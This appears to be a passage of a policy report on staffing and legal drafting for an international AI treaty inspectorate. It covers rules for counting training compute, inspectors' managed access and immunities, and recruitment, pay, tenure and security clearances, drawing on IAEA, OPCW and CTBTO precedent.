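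Facility agreements take a long time to conclude if each one is negotiated separately. Of the 89 countries that host the CTBTO's monitoring facilities, 50 have signed an agreement or arrangement covering matters such as maintenance and customs duties, and 42 of these are in force, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An AI inspectorate with hundreds of sites would want a standard text with blanks to fill in.

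Inspections also depend on national law, because a treaty binds governments and most data centers belong to companies. Under New Zealand's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999*, a senior official can require any person to supply information that the country must give an inspection team. Without a similar law, a government might be unable to compel a cloud company that refused to cooperate.

### Drafting a rule on training runs

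Suppose negotiators have agreed in principle to the limit in the example mandate. The wording below is invented, and real drafters would find more holes in it.

The first version of the rule reads: "No state shall permit a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP." A lawyer would ask what counts as a run, and an engineer would answer that it is a job that someone can stop and restart. A developer could therefore train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, save it, and start a second run from the saved copy. It could also give half the work to a partner in a different country.

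The second version counts by model, adding up all the computation that anyone uses, at any time or place, to set the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists how to add up a distributed run among the disputes that a computation threshold would cause, and counting by model is one possible answer. But under this version the developer can fine-tune a finished model, meaning train it further, and call the result a new model whose count starts at zero.

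In the third version, a model's total includes the total of any earlier model whose parameters it started from. A model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP and fine-tuned with another 3 × 10²³ has a total of 1.1 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. Unfortunately, this version also bans fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, even to improve its Danish, because its original training already used about three times the limit. Drafters could exempt small changes to models that predate the treaty, as long as they capped the total compute used for those changes.

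The European Commission faced a related problem in its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, where it had to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider. It set the threshold at one-third of the computation used to train the original model. That may be sensible for the Commission's purpose, but under this treaty it would let a developer use another 10²⁴ FLOP to modify DeepSeek-V3, which is as much as the treaty's entire limit.

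The fourth version deals with mixed workloads. Many clusters both train models and answer customers' requests, so an operator could record training as customer service. The two are also hard to tell apart in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the model toward the better ones. On the chips, writing those answers looks much like serving customers. The fourth version therefore counts any computation that produces training data or graded answers. If a cluster does any training, all its computation counts as training unless the operator's records show otherwise.

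For example, a thousand H100s could do about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. The operator says that 70 percent of this served customers, leaving 7.5 × 10²³ for training, which is within the limit. But when inspectors rerun a sample of the requests, they can confirm customer use for only 50 percent of the total. The other 1.25 × 10²⁴ counts as training, so the operator is over the limit. This is hard on an honest company with poor records, so the rule should allow time to find better ones.

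Inspectors also need a way to measure the total. For most language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 50 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors can compare this with the chip-hours in the logs. An H100 can do at most about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the job should take at least 250,000 chip-hours, or 625,000 at 40 percent of full speed. If the logs assign it 1.5 million, the operator has something to explain.

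Leaving aside the exemption for older models, the rule might now read:

> A model's training total is all the computation that anyone has used, at any time or place, to set its parameters, including computation that produced its training data. The total includes the training totals of earlier models whose parameters the model started from. On a cluster that does any training, all computation counts as training unless the operator's records show otherwise. Inspectors shall estimate the total twice, once from the model's size and data and once from chip-hours. If either estimate exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, the operator has ten days to explain.

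An inspector could apply this rule with the logs and a calculator. But a developer can still get around it by training a small model on the outputs of a much stronger one, because the rule counts only the computation used to produce those outputs. Counting the stronger model's own training as well would be worse, because so much text online now comes from AI models that nearly every new model would end up with an enormous total.

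Drafters would probably have to leave some loopholes open. Daley warns that opponents of an agreement can present every hypothetical evasion as proof that nobody could verify it. A drafting team therefore has to judge which loopholes are worth closing. That depends partly on how capable a model someone could build by using them, which evaluation staff are well qualified to estimate.

### Managed access, powers and immunities

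Managed access means agreed limits on what inspectors may see, so that they can check compliance without learning unrelated secrets. The test-ban treaty's protocol, in the text published by Department of Justice Canada, has detailed rules for it. The inspected state may cover equipment with shrouds and restrict instruments to detecting relevant kinds of radiation. It may also close off areas of up to four square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. If the inspectors show they need to enter a closed area, some of them may go in for specific tasks, on terms the two sides negotiate.

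These rules suit a search for a blast site in open country, but they would fail in an AI treaty because most data centers would fit inside one closed area. The protocol also keeps inspectors out of most buildings until the treaty's council approves a second phase of the inspection. The first phase can last 25 days, which would give an operator time to move a lot of servers. An AI protocol would need much finer restrictions, such as letting inspectors open one rack but not the next, or take a file's hash but not the file. Daley would also let the inspected side check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed, though he considers it unproven that monitoring could separate evidence of compliance from secrets this cleanly.

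The IAEA's rules are a better model because they cover routine visits to working commercial plants. A state can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and let inspectors read them there. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can also request managed access to protect commercial secrets, but the restrictions must still let the agency give credible assurance that nothing is undeclared.

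The test-ban protocol expands inspectors' powers in stages. They begin by taking photographs, measuring radiation and collecting samples. They can use ground-penetrating radar only in the second phase, and drilling requires a separate vote. An AI treaty could start with counting chips, then allow inspectors to read logs, then rerun jobs, and finally conduct destructive laboratory tests. Test-ban inspectors decide how to proceed within their mandate, which names the team members and lists their equipment. The host country may accompany them everywhere, check their equipment and keep any photographs of sensitive places that are unrelated to the inspection.

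Inspectors have much the same immunities as diplomats. The host cannot arrest them, search their papers or tax their equipment, and it can never prosecute them for their official acts unless the organization's head waives immunity. They must still respect local law. Immunity matters for AI because inspectors who copy a company's logs might otherwise be prosecuted under laws on trade secrets or computer misuse. A local engineer who helps them has no immunity, so an AI treaty should probably protect employees who cooperate.

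### The CTBTO's unfinished manual

The test-ban treaty leaves many details to an operational manual, including how to conduct overflights and analyze samples. Inspector training must also follow the manual's procedures, according to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*. CTBTO's *On-site inspection operational manual* (1998), a 68-page first draft of a single chapter, dates from August of that year. The manual was still a draft at the end of 2025.

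One reason is that nobody will need it until the treaty is in force, when the first conference of its members will approve it. But a leaked cable from the US Mission to the UN in Vienna, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2009), shows how slow the drafting was even when delegations were working on it. The cable gives the American delegation's account of nine days of talks in August 2009, and it portrays Iran unfavorably.

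Delegations went through the text line by line and put disputed passages in brackets for later. They disagreed constantly about how much detail to include. Iran listed eight additions it wanted on passive seismic monitoring (listening for aftershocks). Japan and Iran questioned changing the spacing between instruments from 3–6 kilometers to 3–5. The United States and Britain wanted to leave more to the inspectors' judgment. Russia wanted the host to have the source code of all the inspectors' software, a demand an AI inspectorate should also expect.

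Some of the arguments predated the manual. *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty's verification article, explains that some states had tried during the original negotiations to bar inspection requests based on national intelligence. In 2009 Iran proposed that the treaty's council use such information only if all its members agreed. The US delegation said this proposal was outside the treaty. It also complained that the group was writing procedures for concepts that had not been agreed on.

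Argentina's experts were not due until the second week, and China's had trouble getting visas. The chairman's plan would have taken until 2013 just to review the existing text, and Iran rejected any deadline.

Yet even an unfinished manual can be useful. Inspectors used a test version in a 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan, and evaluators found it satisfactory for that purpose (Sweeney, *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16*, 2009). They also found gaps, such as the question of whether the host could look into the inspectors' data system. Jordan hosted a second full exercise in 2014. For the third, in Namibia, the CTBTO froze one version of the draft so that people could train with it. That exercise was due to run from October 10 to November 20, 2026, with about 250 experts (Xinhua, *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise*, 2026).

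An AI treaty could avoid much of this delay by letting the head of the inspectorate issue a provisional manual that applies until members agree on a final one.

### What the institutes' lawyers write now

UK AISI and CAISI test models under voluntary agreements with developers. Few of these agreements are public, but each has to cover which models the institute will test, when, who sees the results and how the testers will protect secrets. Staff who write them learn what AI companies consider confidential, which would help with managed access. They get little practice in writing for a reader who is looking for loopholes, because a developer that dislikes a voluntary agreement can leave it. UK AISI had no legal remedy when it lost access to new American models in September.

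The EU AI Office's lawyers have more relevant experience. The law they work with puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this category if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so they have already had to consider what counts toward that total. When the office formally requests information, it has to state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and a company can contest a fine in court. This work prepares the lawyers well for writing definitions and findings, but less well for writing rules on entering a foreign government's building. A court can also settle what European law means, whereas the parties to a treaty may disagree about its meaning for decades. People with experience of treaty work mostly come from foreign ministries and the existing inspectorates.

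### Who should draft, and when

The first drafting team should start before formal negotiations. It needs a treaty lawyer, a machine-learning engineer, a data-center engineer and a chip specialist to test definitions on real training logs. Daley points out that an international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the test-ban treaty's verification system. AI is changing too fast to wait that long, but some preparation time is unavoidable. Even after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered, the IAEA's staff worked for four years before a committee agreed on the text of the Additional Protocol, according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an analysis of the American version.

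The same people should be present when negotiators write the treaty article, because the definition of a training total and the right to enter buildings will be very hard to change afterwards. Writing the protocol would also require someone who has led inspections, a security engineer who knows what a host will want to hide, and lawyers who know the national laws of the main host countries.

Procedure writers should begin the manual while the protocol is still being negotiated, and test each draft in a mock inspection. If inspectors can't follow a procedure, the protocol may be at fault, and it is much easier to correct before anyone has signed it. The example mandate gives states only 120 days to file their chip registers, so the forms, a provisional manual and a standard facility agreement would have to be ready when the treaty took effect. The institutes could lend machine-learning engineers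 for this work now, but most of the other staff would have to come from elsewhere.

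## Recruiting and keeping inspectors

Where the other staff would come from depends partly on who employs them. Some treaties rely on full-time international inspectors and others on experts who leave their regular jobs when an inspection comes up. In most cases, though, governments send their own officials to inspect one another.

### Who employs the inspectors

*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) examines who does the inspecting in the same 99 verification mechanisms that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used. Two-country treaties nearly always use the parties' own inspectors, and so do about 20 of the 38 mechanisms in treaties with more than two parties. Another ten of the 38 use a body that the treaty created, such as the OPCW, and the remaining eight use an outside body.

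The number of members explains much of this pattern. Two countries can easily swap inspection teams, but if 50 countries all inspected one another, they would have to arrange 2,450 sets of visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

Institutions run only 21 of the 99 mechanisms, but these include nine of the 13 that provide for confrontational challenge inspections. Their inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors examine particular items in more depth. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when the parties are adversaries. That is plausible, but the data cover only treaty provisions and don't measure what governments have done.

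Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments start with direct oversight of AI labs and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Their data give little support for starting with the labs. In a two-country treaty, each government tolerates inspectors because it can send its own in return, but a company has no such right.

| Arrangement | Readiness | Independence | Access to scarce skills |
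|---|---|---|---|
| Standing corps, as at the IAEA | High, because inspectors have no other job and know the procedures | High, if all members share the cost of salaries | Poor where companies pay far more |
| Roster, as at the CTBTO | Depends on employers releasing people at short notice | Lower, because the experts go back to those employers | Good, since experts keep their pay and stay up to date |
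| Parties' own inspectors | High for large states that can station people abroad | Low in the eyes of other countries | Good for the United States and China, poor for small members |

The example mandate would be hard to staff from a roster. Inspectors would have to arrive within a day, and many experts on an AI roster would work for companies that own data centers. An employer might be slow to release an engineer to inspect a rival, and it should never release one to inspect its own data centers. A roster would work better for the specialists who strip chips in a laboratory, where a week's delay does little harm.

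American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve the larger permitted training runs on site, and each government might insist on sending its own people. An AI treaty would therefore probably end up with a standing corps for counts and short-notice visits, a roster of people with rare laboratory skills, and national inspectors wherever the two governments refused to rely on anyone else.

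### The IAEA's shortage in 2005

A standing corps has to compete for staff every year, and the IAEA has often found this hard. Sanders, who worked for the US arms control agency, described attracting well-qualified Americans as a challenge in *The International Safeguards Profession* (1986). By then, American officials were tracking vacancies in advance and sending candidates and their spouses on courses about living abroad.

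In 2005 GAO warned of a "looming human capital crisis" at the IAEA. The IAEA's safeguards department had 552 staff in 2004, of whom 251 were inspectors. Of its 75 senior inspectors and top managers, 38 were going to retire within five years. Those retiring included several experts in uranium enrichment, just as the search for secret enrichment plants was making their knowledge more valuable.

Replacements were hard to find. Fewer than 10 percent of applicants for inspector posts in 2004 were well qualified. The agency wanted six years of nuclear experience and knowledge of enrichment or reprocessing, and only a few countries have people with that background. Fewer students were choosing nuclear engineering, and private companies competed hard for those who did.

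Hiring took six months on average. The agency often filled a post only after the previous expert had left, so the work went undone in the meantime and the two never met. One senior technician's job, analyzing environmental samples, stayed vacant for more than two years.

Some of the shortage came from the agency's own rules. Staff normally had to retire at 62, or at 60 if they had joined before 1990. One man who left under this rule had worked there for 25 years and had headed sections in all three inspection divisions. In 2003 the agency asked the United States for a specialist in environmental samples, then rejected the candidate because he was 62. The United States employed him instead and lent him to the agency as a part-time consultant, which cost more.

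Managers were also under pressure to cut "support staff", a category that included equipment technicians and open-source analysts as well as secretaries. The agency had too few technicians to properly test new monitoring systems at Chernobyl and at a site in Switzerland before they went into use. An AI inspectorate could easily repeat this mistake, because the people who maintain its cameras and network taps would look less important than its inspectors on an organization chart.

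The IAEA began to work out which skills it lacked and to recruit directly from nuclear plants in five countries. American officials doubted it was moving fast enough.

### A flat budget

When GAO reviewed the agency again in 2024, it emphasized funding more. The number of inspectors depends on the regular budget, which members have generally allowed to grow only with inflation since the 1980s. Voluntary contributions can pay for equipment, training and some temporary staff, but not for inspectors' salaries, because the agency won't let its core work depend on money that might not arrive the next year.

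Inflation has sometimes cut that budget in real terms. By October 2022 the agency's money bought 11 percent less than in July 2021. The agency calculated that it needed an increase of 9.9 percent for 2023 to stay level, but its members approved 4.9 percent. One new fuel plant in Japan will need eight or nine more inspectors, and the division that covers the region has about 80.

The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports that 199 of 1,335 professional posts across the whole agency were vacant in June 2025, up from 144 two years earlier, because tight budgets had delayed recruitment. Over those two years, 249 professionals left and 175 joined. In the safeguards department, 30 professionals will reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027.

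Applicants, however, are plentiful, with an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy. The figures from 2004 suggest that a large number of applications doesn't necessarily mean many well-qualified applicants, but even when the candidates are good, an agency can't hire them if it can't afford to fill the post.

A flat budget would strain an AI inspectorate sooner than a nuclear one, because the number of chips to check would probably grow much faster than the number of nuclear plants. Member states could contribute according to how many chips they declare. A yearly fee of $10 per chip would raise $40 million from 4 million H100s. Any fee gives states a reason to declare fewer chips, but $10 is trivial compared with the more than $20,000 that each chip costs.

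### Geographic balance

International bodies must consider nationality as well as merit when hiring. The IAEA's statute makes competence and integrity the main considerations, but it also requires the agency to recruit from as many countries as possible and to take account of what each member pays. The chemical weapons treaty has a similar rule on recruiting widely. Governments care where staff come from because they are more likely to accept findings from a body that employs some of their own citizens, and because the jobs are attractive.

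In 2025 the IAEA employed professionals from 108 of its 180 member states, and about 35 percent of those professionals came from developing countries. Two regions had fewer staff than their financial contributions would warrant, the Far East by 52 people and North America by 31. Companies in these regions design and make most AI chips and train most of the leading models. The shortfall partly reflects how much those countries contribute, so it doesn't prove that their engineers are unusually reluctant to move to Vienna. But it is a bad sign for an AI inspectorate, which would need to hire mostly from the same places.

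Geographic balance would be easier to achieve in some AI inspection jobs than in others. Many countries have server technicians, accountants and forensic examiners, but people who have managed very large training runs are concentrated in a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese. A strict quota would therefore leave some posts that require this experience empty. The inspectorate could apply its geographic targets to the staff as a whole and exempt the rarest specialties.

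### Cost-free experts

When the IAEA lacks a skill or can't afford it, a government may lend it a cost-free expert, a specialist whose salary that government pays in full or in part. These appointments last one to seven years. In 2022 voluntary contributions paid for 35 cost-free experts in the safeguards program, along with 24 junior professional officers, young professionals on assignments of about two years. They worked on subjects such as nuclear fuel analysis, training and data evaluation.

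Borrowed experts let the agency get around its pay scale and flat budget, but they also make it depend on a few donors. GAO counted 410 requests for technical support in 2022. The United States accepted 105, the European Commission came next with 35, and China accepted three. An American committee, with members from the departments of Energy, State and Defense and the nuclear regulator, decides which requests the United States will fund. The United States also supplied nearly two-thirds of that year's voluntary cash contributions for safeguards.

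These figures show no sign that donors influence findings, and most governments seem to regard the arrangement as normal. It would come under more strain in an AI treaty, because the main donor and the main suspect could well be rivals. If the inspectorate had 20 analysts who reran training jobs, Washington paid 15 of them, and they accused a Chinese company of exceeding the limit, Beijing could object to who paid the analysts and would have little need to dispute the evidence.

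One solution is for the United States and China to lend equal numbers of experts, with one from each country working on every case. Another is a pooled fund that the inspectorate uses to pay experts it chooses itself. Either way, the inspectorate should copy the IAEA's rule against paying inspectors' salaries from voluntary contributions. The IAEA's stated reason is that such contributions are unreliable, but the rule also ensures that no inspector owes the job to one government.

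### The OPCW's seven-year limit

The OPCW doesn't want its inspectors to make a career there. Since 1999 its rules have limited nearly all professional staff, apart from language specialists, to seven years in total. New inspectors start with a two-year appointment, according to its recruitment notice *Inspector P 3*. The OPCW pays twice as much as they do into a savings fund, so they have some capital when they leave.

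A seven-year limit on service regularly opens posts to people from other countries and keeps any group from becoming entrenched. It also forces people out when they are most useful. Thirty-five inspectors, including 21 team leaders, reached the limit in 2023, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). That was about a third of an inspectorate of roughly 100. The timing was bad because junior inspectors had gained less experience than usual during the pandemic.

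The members have kept the limit but made one exception after another.

| Date | Exception |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The Director-General may rehire former inspectors |
| 2017, 2019, 2022 and 2024 | Members renew this permission |
| November 2023 | Up to ten staff may stay beyond seven years, one year at a time, for at most three more years |
| March 2025 | Former staff may return for another seven years, in up to 20 posts at a time |

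OPCW members set strict conditions for rehiring inspectors. Under *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019), a former inspector could return for no more than three years, after a break, and only if no other qualified candidate was available. Rehired inspectors could make up at most 20 percent of those in service. In 2024 members changed the limit to 20 percent of authorized posts, which allows more rehiring when posts are vacant. If only 80 of 100 posts were filled, for example, the limit would rise from 16 people to 20. The 2019 and 2024 texts both call rehiring "an exceptional and interim measure", though by 2024 it had lasted ten years.

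The OPCW (2023) acknowledged in a formal decision that the limit might keep its staff from working as effectively as they could. Most delegations wanted modest changes. But according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), they could not agree on a general right to rehire former staff because some feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Each experienced person who returns fills a post that might have gone to someone from a new country. The members settled for the ten extensions and postponed a decision on rehiring.

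The OPCW's members returned to the issue in March 2025, when they adopted an amendment proposed by Mexico and New Zealand (OPCW, 2025). The Director-General may now open a limited number of posts to former staff, who compete with other candidates. They should normally have been away for at least three years, though the Director-General can waive this, and nobody can return under the policy more than once. The members will review the policy in 2027. The United States supported the amendment but wanted continued scrutiny of the waiver power (*Statement on Agenda Item 11*).

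Permission to rehire former inspectors doesn't guarantee that any will apply. In summer 2026 the OPCW had to advertise a second time for one to serve as a health and safety specialist. *Inspector (Advanced Health and Safety Specialist) (P-3) Rehire (Re-advertised)* requires a registered paramedic with recent clinical experience, who must pass a fitness test and can stay for at most three years. One notice is weak evidence, but few former inspectors have probably kept up a paramedic's license since leaving.

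The right limit on an AI inspector's tenure depends on the job. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, so a machine-learning specialist who has spent seven years away from large training runs may be badly out of date. Team leaders who know how hosts delay and mislead inspectors become more valuable with time, as do accountants who know the history of the chip register. An AI inspectorate could rotate the specialists and offer the others long-term careers. Whatever limits it chose, it should stagger the first contracts so that the people hired in its first year don't all leave at once.

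### The pay gap

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspector salaries in recent job notices mostly match those figures, though senior inspectors earn more.

| Job | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| OPCW inspector, middle grade | About $104,600 |
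| IAEA inspector, middle grade | About $106,700, tax-free |
| IAEA senior inspector | About $156,900, tax-free |
| Technical staff at the British and American institutes | Up to about $195,000 |
| Senior machine-learning engineer at a leading AI company | $500,000 to $3 million |

The IAEA figures come from two job postings, *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* and *Senior Inspector(P5)*, as copied on a job board. Both jobs pay a base salary plus a cost-of-living allowance. Inspectors also get a rental subsidy, help with their children's school fees and six weeks of leave.

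Because IAEA salaries are tax-free, the pay gap with the institutes is smaller than it looks. Someone who pays 30 percent in tax would need a salary of about $152,000 to match the middle-grade inspector's take-home pay, and $224,000 to match the senior one's. An evaluator from London or Washington could move to an inspectorate on the IAEA's terms without losing much income, and some would gain.

Tax does little to close the gap with industry. An engineer who earns $500,000, the bottom of the industry range, and pays 40 percent in tax keeps $300,000, nearly three times the middle-grade inspector's pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think the problem will be worse in AI because arms control usually recruits from fields with few private alternatives. GAO's account of 2005 shows that nuclear experts did have alternatives, and if the IAEA struggled to recruit them against ordinary industrial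 salaries, the outlook for AI is even worse.

The IAEA can't raise its pay on its own because a commission sets salaries across the United Nations system, according to the IAEA's *Conditions of employment for professional staff*. A new AI body could stay outside that system. Paying 20 machine-learning specialists $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. That equals all the money Congress gives the American institute, but only about 6 percent of the IAEA's regular safeguards budget in 2022. The money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the resentment it would cause, since the specialists would earn three times as much as the senior inspectors who led them.

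Some people will accept lower pay for work they believe in. The institutes already rely on this, and there is some evidence for it among former IAEA staff. In *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization*, Gallucci and Poe (2015) surveyed 20 Americans who had returned from the agency, and 90 percent ranked the substance of their work above secure funding. But these people had already chosen to work at the IAEA, so we can't infer much from them about engineers who never considered it.

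### Short tours

More engineers might give up an industry salary for two years than for a whole career. Short tours would also bring in people who had recently worked on the newest chips and models. The main drawback is the time it takes to learn the job. IAEA officials told GAO that inspectors, technicians and engineers usually need one to two years to become fully capable. If it takes 18 months, someone on a two-year tour is fully capable for six months, or a quarter of the tour, compared with nearly 80 percent of a seven-year tour.

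Short tours suit roles that closely resemble the person's previous work. An engineer who has trained large models could probably start rerunning a declared computing job within weeks. Leading a team into a hostile country's data center has no equivalent in industry, so nobody should do it on a two-year contract.

An inspectorate could also recruit people near the end of their careers. Some engineers have earned enough at AI companies to stop worrying about salary, and they might like a few years of public service. To hire them, the inspectorate would need a more flexible retirement rule than the one that kept the IAEA from hiring its sample specialist.

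### Secondment from the institutes

An evaluation institute could second analysts to an inspectorate, lending them while keeping their jobs open. They would bring back knowledge of verification that the institutes now lack. An institute could lend only a few, however. If the American institute has between 30 and 80 people, lending five would take away between 6 and 17 percent of its staff.

Secondment also works only if people expect the time abroad to help their careers, and Americans returning from the IAEA have had mixed results. Gallucci and Poe first interviewed 11 former staff by telephone. Most had returned home smoothly and wanted to stay in nuclear safeguards, but several then spent 80 to 90 percent of their time on other projects. In a follow-up survey, 90 percent said they had come back with valuable skills, but slightly more than half felt their employers did not value or use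 those skills well. More than half spent less than one day a week on safeguards work, and a quarter spent none.

Respondents mostly blamed a lack of funding. One former inspector joined a company that made verification equipment and was given an administrative job, even though she had used such equipment in the field. A senior official said that most federal agencies outside the nuclear laboratories didn't count time at the IAEA toward a career. Inspectors' spouses often could not find work in Vienna.

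The survey went to only 35 people, all of them American, and it is 11 years old. Its participants were also more attached to their field than most AI engineers would be to treaty inspection. Still, it points to an easy improvement. Before anyone leaves, the institute should promise in writing that they can return to a post at the same grade or higher that uses what they have learned. Otherwise, if the first few return to worse posts, ambitious staff may decide not to go.

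### Recruiting from other trades

The pay gap matters most for machine-learning researchers, and an inspectorate under the example mandate would need them for only some of its work. Most of the other staff would come from data centers, chip-testing laboratories, police forensic units and customs services. These employers generally pay much less than AI companies pay their researchers, so a tax-free $107,000, plus help with rent and school fees, could be a good offer.

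The inspectorate's offer to recruits might not be good enough in every field. Companies building data centers quickly also need experienced electrical engineers and are probably bidding up their pay. Chip-test engineers may be harder to attract than server technicians, because they are rarer and their employers can afford to keep them. Forensic examiners and customs investigators look like the best prospects, since many already work for governments and are used to public pay scales.

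The IAEA looked for inspectors at nuclear plants, and its experience suggests seeking candidates where they work instead of waiting for them to read an international job board. It also suggests starting before posts are vacant. An inspectorate knows years in advance when contracts will end, so it can begin the search a year early and have the outgoing and new inspectors work together for a few months. A flat budget discourages this because the inspectorate has to pay two salaries for one post during the overlap.

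An inspectorate could reserve perhaps 20 better-paid, fixed-term posts for machine-learning specialists and recruit everyone else at ordinary international pay rates. It would then have to outbid AI companies only for that small group.

### Conflicts of interest

Recruiting from AI companies creates conflicts of interest, which get worse as tours get shorter. An inspector earning $107,000 who finds a gap in a company's logs may hope to work there next year for $500,000. Even without a bribe, that inspector may accept a weak explanation or decide that the gap is too small to report. An inspector who owns shares in a rival has the opposite temptation, because a damaging finding could raise the value of those shares.

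Inspectors also learn things that competitors would pay for. After a few years of visits, a power engineer would know how several companies cool their chips and how much spare capacity they have. A new employer could benefit from these secrets without ever asking for them.

The IAEA has had to deal with a milder version of this problem among its consultants, of whom it had 280 in June 2025. It has strengthened the terms of their contracts on conflicts of interest, including possible commercial advantage, and it tells the managers who hire them what to look for. That may be enough for an adviser with one narrow task. Someone who can accuse a company of breaking a treaty needs stricter rules, such as these:

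- Inspectors declare their investments and sell any shares, options or other stakes in companies that the treaty covers
- Nobody inspects a former employer for at least two years
- At least two people with different former employers sign each technical finding
- Inspectors who leave wait a year before joining a company they have inspected, and the inspectorate pays them in the meantime
- Companies may not pay or lend inspectors

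The paid waiting period is affordable. If 20 specialists on three-year terms left at an even rate, about seven would go each year. Paying those seven the IAEA's middle-grade salary for another year would cost roughly $700,000. But the wait would put some people off, because a year away from the newest models is a long time in AI, and many would find an ordinary inspector's salary too low to make up for it.

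The rule against inspecting a former employer excludes the inspectors who know that company's systems best. If two of six workload analysts came from the same company, only four could inspect its sites, and those four would know less about how its engineers record their work. The other two could still train colleagues in general methods, as long as they stayed out of the case and did not reveal trade secrets.

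Requiring inspectors to sell their shares in AI companies may be the hardest rule to enforce. Much of an AI engineer's pay comes as stock, often in companies whose shares don't trade publicly. An independent trustee could hold shares that an inspector can't sell, but the inspector would still know which company issued them, and should not inspect that company or its direct competitors. Because there are so few leading AI companies, this could bar the inspector from most of the large sites.

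Clear rules about which sites an inspector may not visit would protect inspectors as well as the treaty. The White House removed the American institute's director after four days, reportedly in part because of hostility to his former employer. Governments would find similar reasons to object to inspectors who came from OpenAI or Alibaba. If the rules already kept those inspectors away from certain sites, governments would find it harder to argue that they should not have the job at all.

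## Clearances, nationality and secrecy

Governments can object to an inspector's nationality as easily as to a former employer. American officials would not want a Chinese engineer in a data center that runs military software, however honest the engineer, and Chinese officials would feel the same about an American. Governments manage this risk at home with security clearances, but an international body can't, because a clearance is one government's judgment that a person can be trusted with its own secrets.

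### Whose secrets a clearance protects

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may see its classified information. The applicant lists years of addresses, jobs, debts and foreign contacts. Investigators compare the answers with police and intelligence files, and an official decides whether the applicant is likely to leak secrets or give in to pressure.

Much of the pressure that worries officials who grant clearances would come from other governments, so a clearance is evidence of loyalty to one state. A rival may see that as a reason to keep the holder out. American officials can give some weight to a British clearance because the two countries share intelligence, but Chinese officials could conclude only that the holder had satisfied Britain's security services. Chinese officials might well be more suspicious of an American with a Top Secret clearance than of one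 who had never applied.

The checks also work poorly for foreigners, because an investigator in London can't count on a frank answer from the police in Chengdu. Clearance rules therefore usually require long residence, citizenship or both.

### Nationality rules at the institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship. Every recruit needs a criminal record check and a basic security check. *Sub Team Lead*, an AISI advert for a research job, also states a strong preference for people who could pass a Counter Terrorist Check, the next level up.

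The rules tighten as the work gets more sensitive. AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, from August 2026, requires Security Check clearance and then Developed Vetting, the highest of the usual levels. Applicants should normally have lived in Britain for five years for the Security Check and about ten for Developed Vetting, though the institute's careers page gives a minimum of two years for the Security Check. Applicants state on the form whether they are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which have a long-standing intelligence partnership. An older notice, AISI's *Research Scientist*, described Developed Vetting as "largely restricted to UK nationals".

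CAISI employs only US citizens, and at the end of September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring. Jobs that require citizenship don't always require a clearance. *Apply on USAJobs*, CAISI's December 2025 notice for a research scientist, mentions no clearance, but the center's cyber post was open only to people who already had one.

An inspectorate that borrowed staff from the institutes would therefore get Americans from one and, for the most sensitive subjects, mainly Britons from the other. The secrecy rules attached to their clearances could also limit what they tell colleagues. If an American analyst recognized a Chinese building from classified satellite images seen in an earlier job, telling a colleague from another country could be a crime.

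### How long vetting takes

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that employees of American defense contractors wait an average of 243 days for a Top Secret clearance. Starting the case takes 20 days, the investigation 97, and the decision 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives the government's own figure, which is lower. High-risk cases, which include Top Secret clearances, took 148 days in early 2026, down from 220 two quarters earlier but still above the target of 75. This figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and covers the whole executive branch instead of just contractors, so the two numbers don't necessarily conflict. Neither is very reliable, because GAO found in December 2025 that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it had reviewed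 for 2024 was inaccurate or incomplete.

About 80 percent of people can start work after a preliminary check, without waiting for the final decision, according to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). This is less useful in a job that involves classified files from the first day.

Clearance delays can hold up many hires at once. Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly to prevent the 'worst that could happen'*, reported in September that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, had screened and hired about 250 people who were still waiting for clearances. That is as many people as UK AISI employed in August 2025, and almost exactly as many inspectors as the IAEA had in 2004. CISA had lost about a third of its staff and was trying to fill some 600 jobs. Its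 acting director did not say how long the 250 had waited, so the figure is better evidence of how many people are waiting than of how long clearances take.

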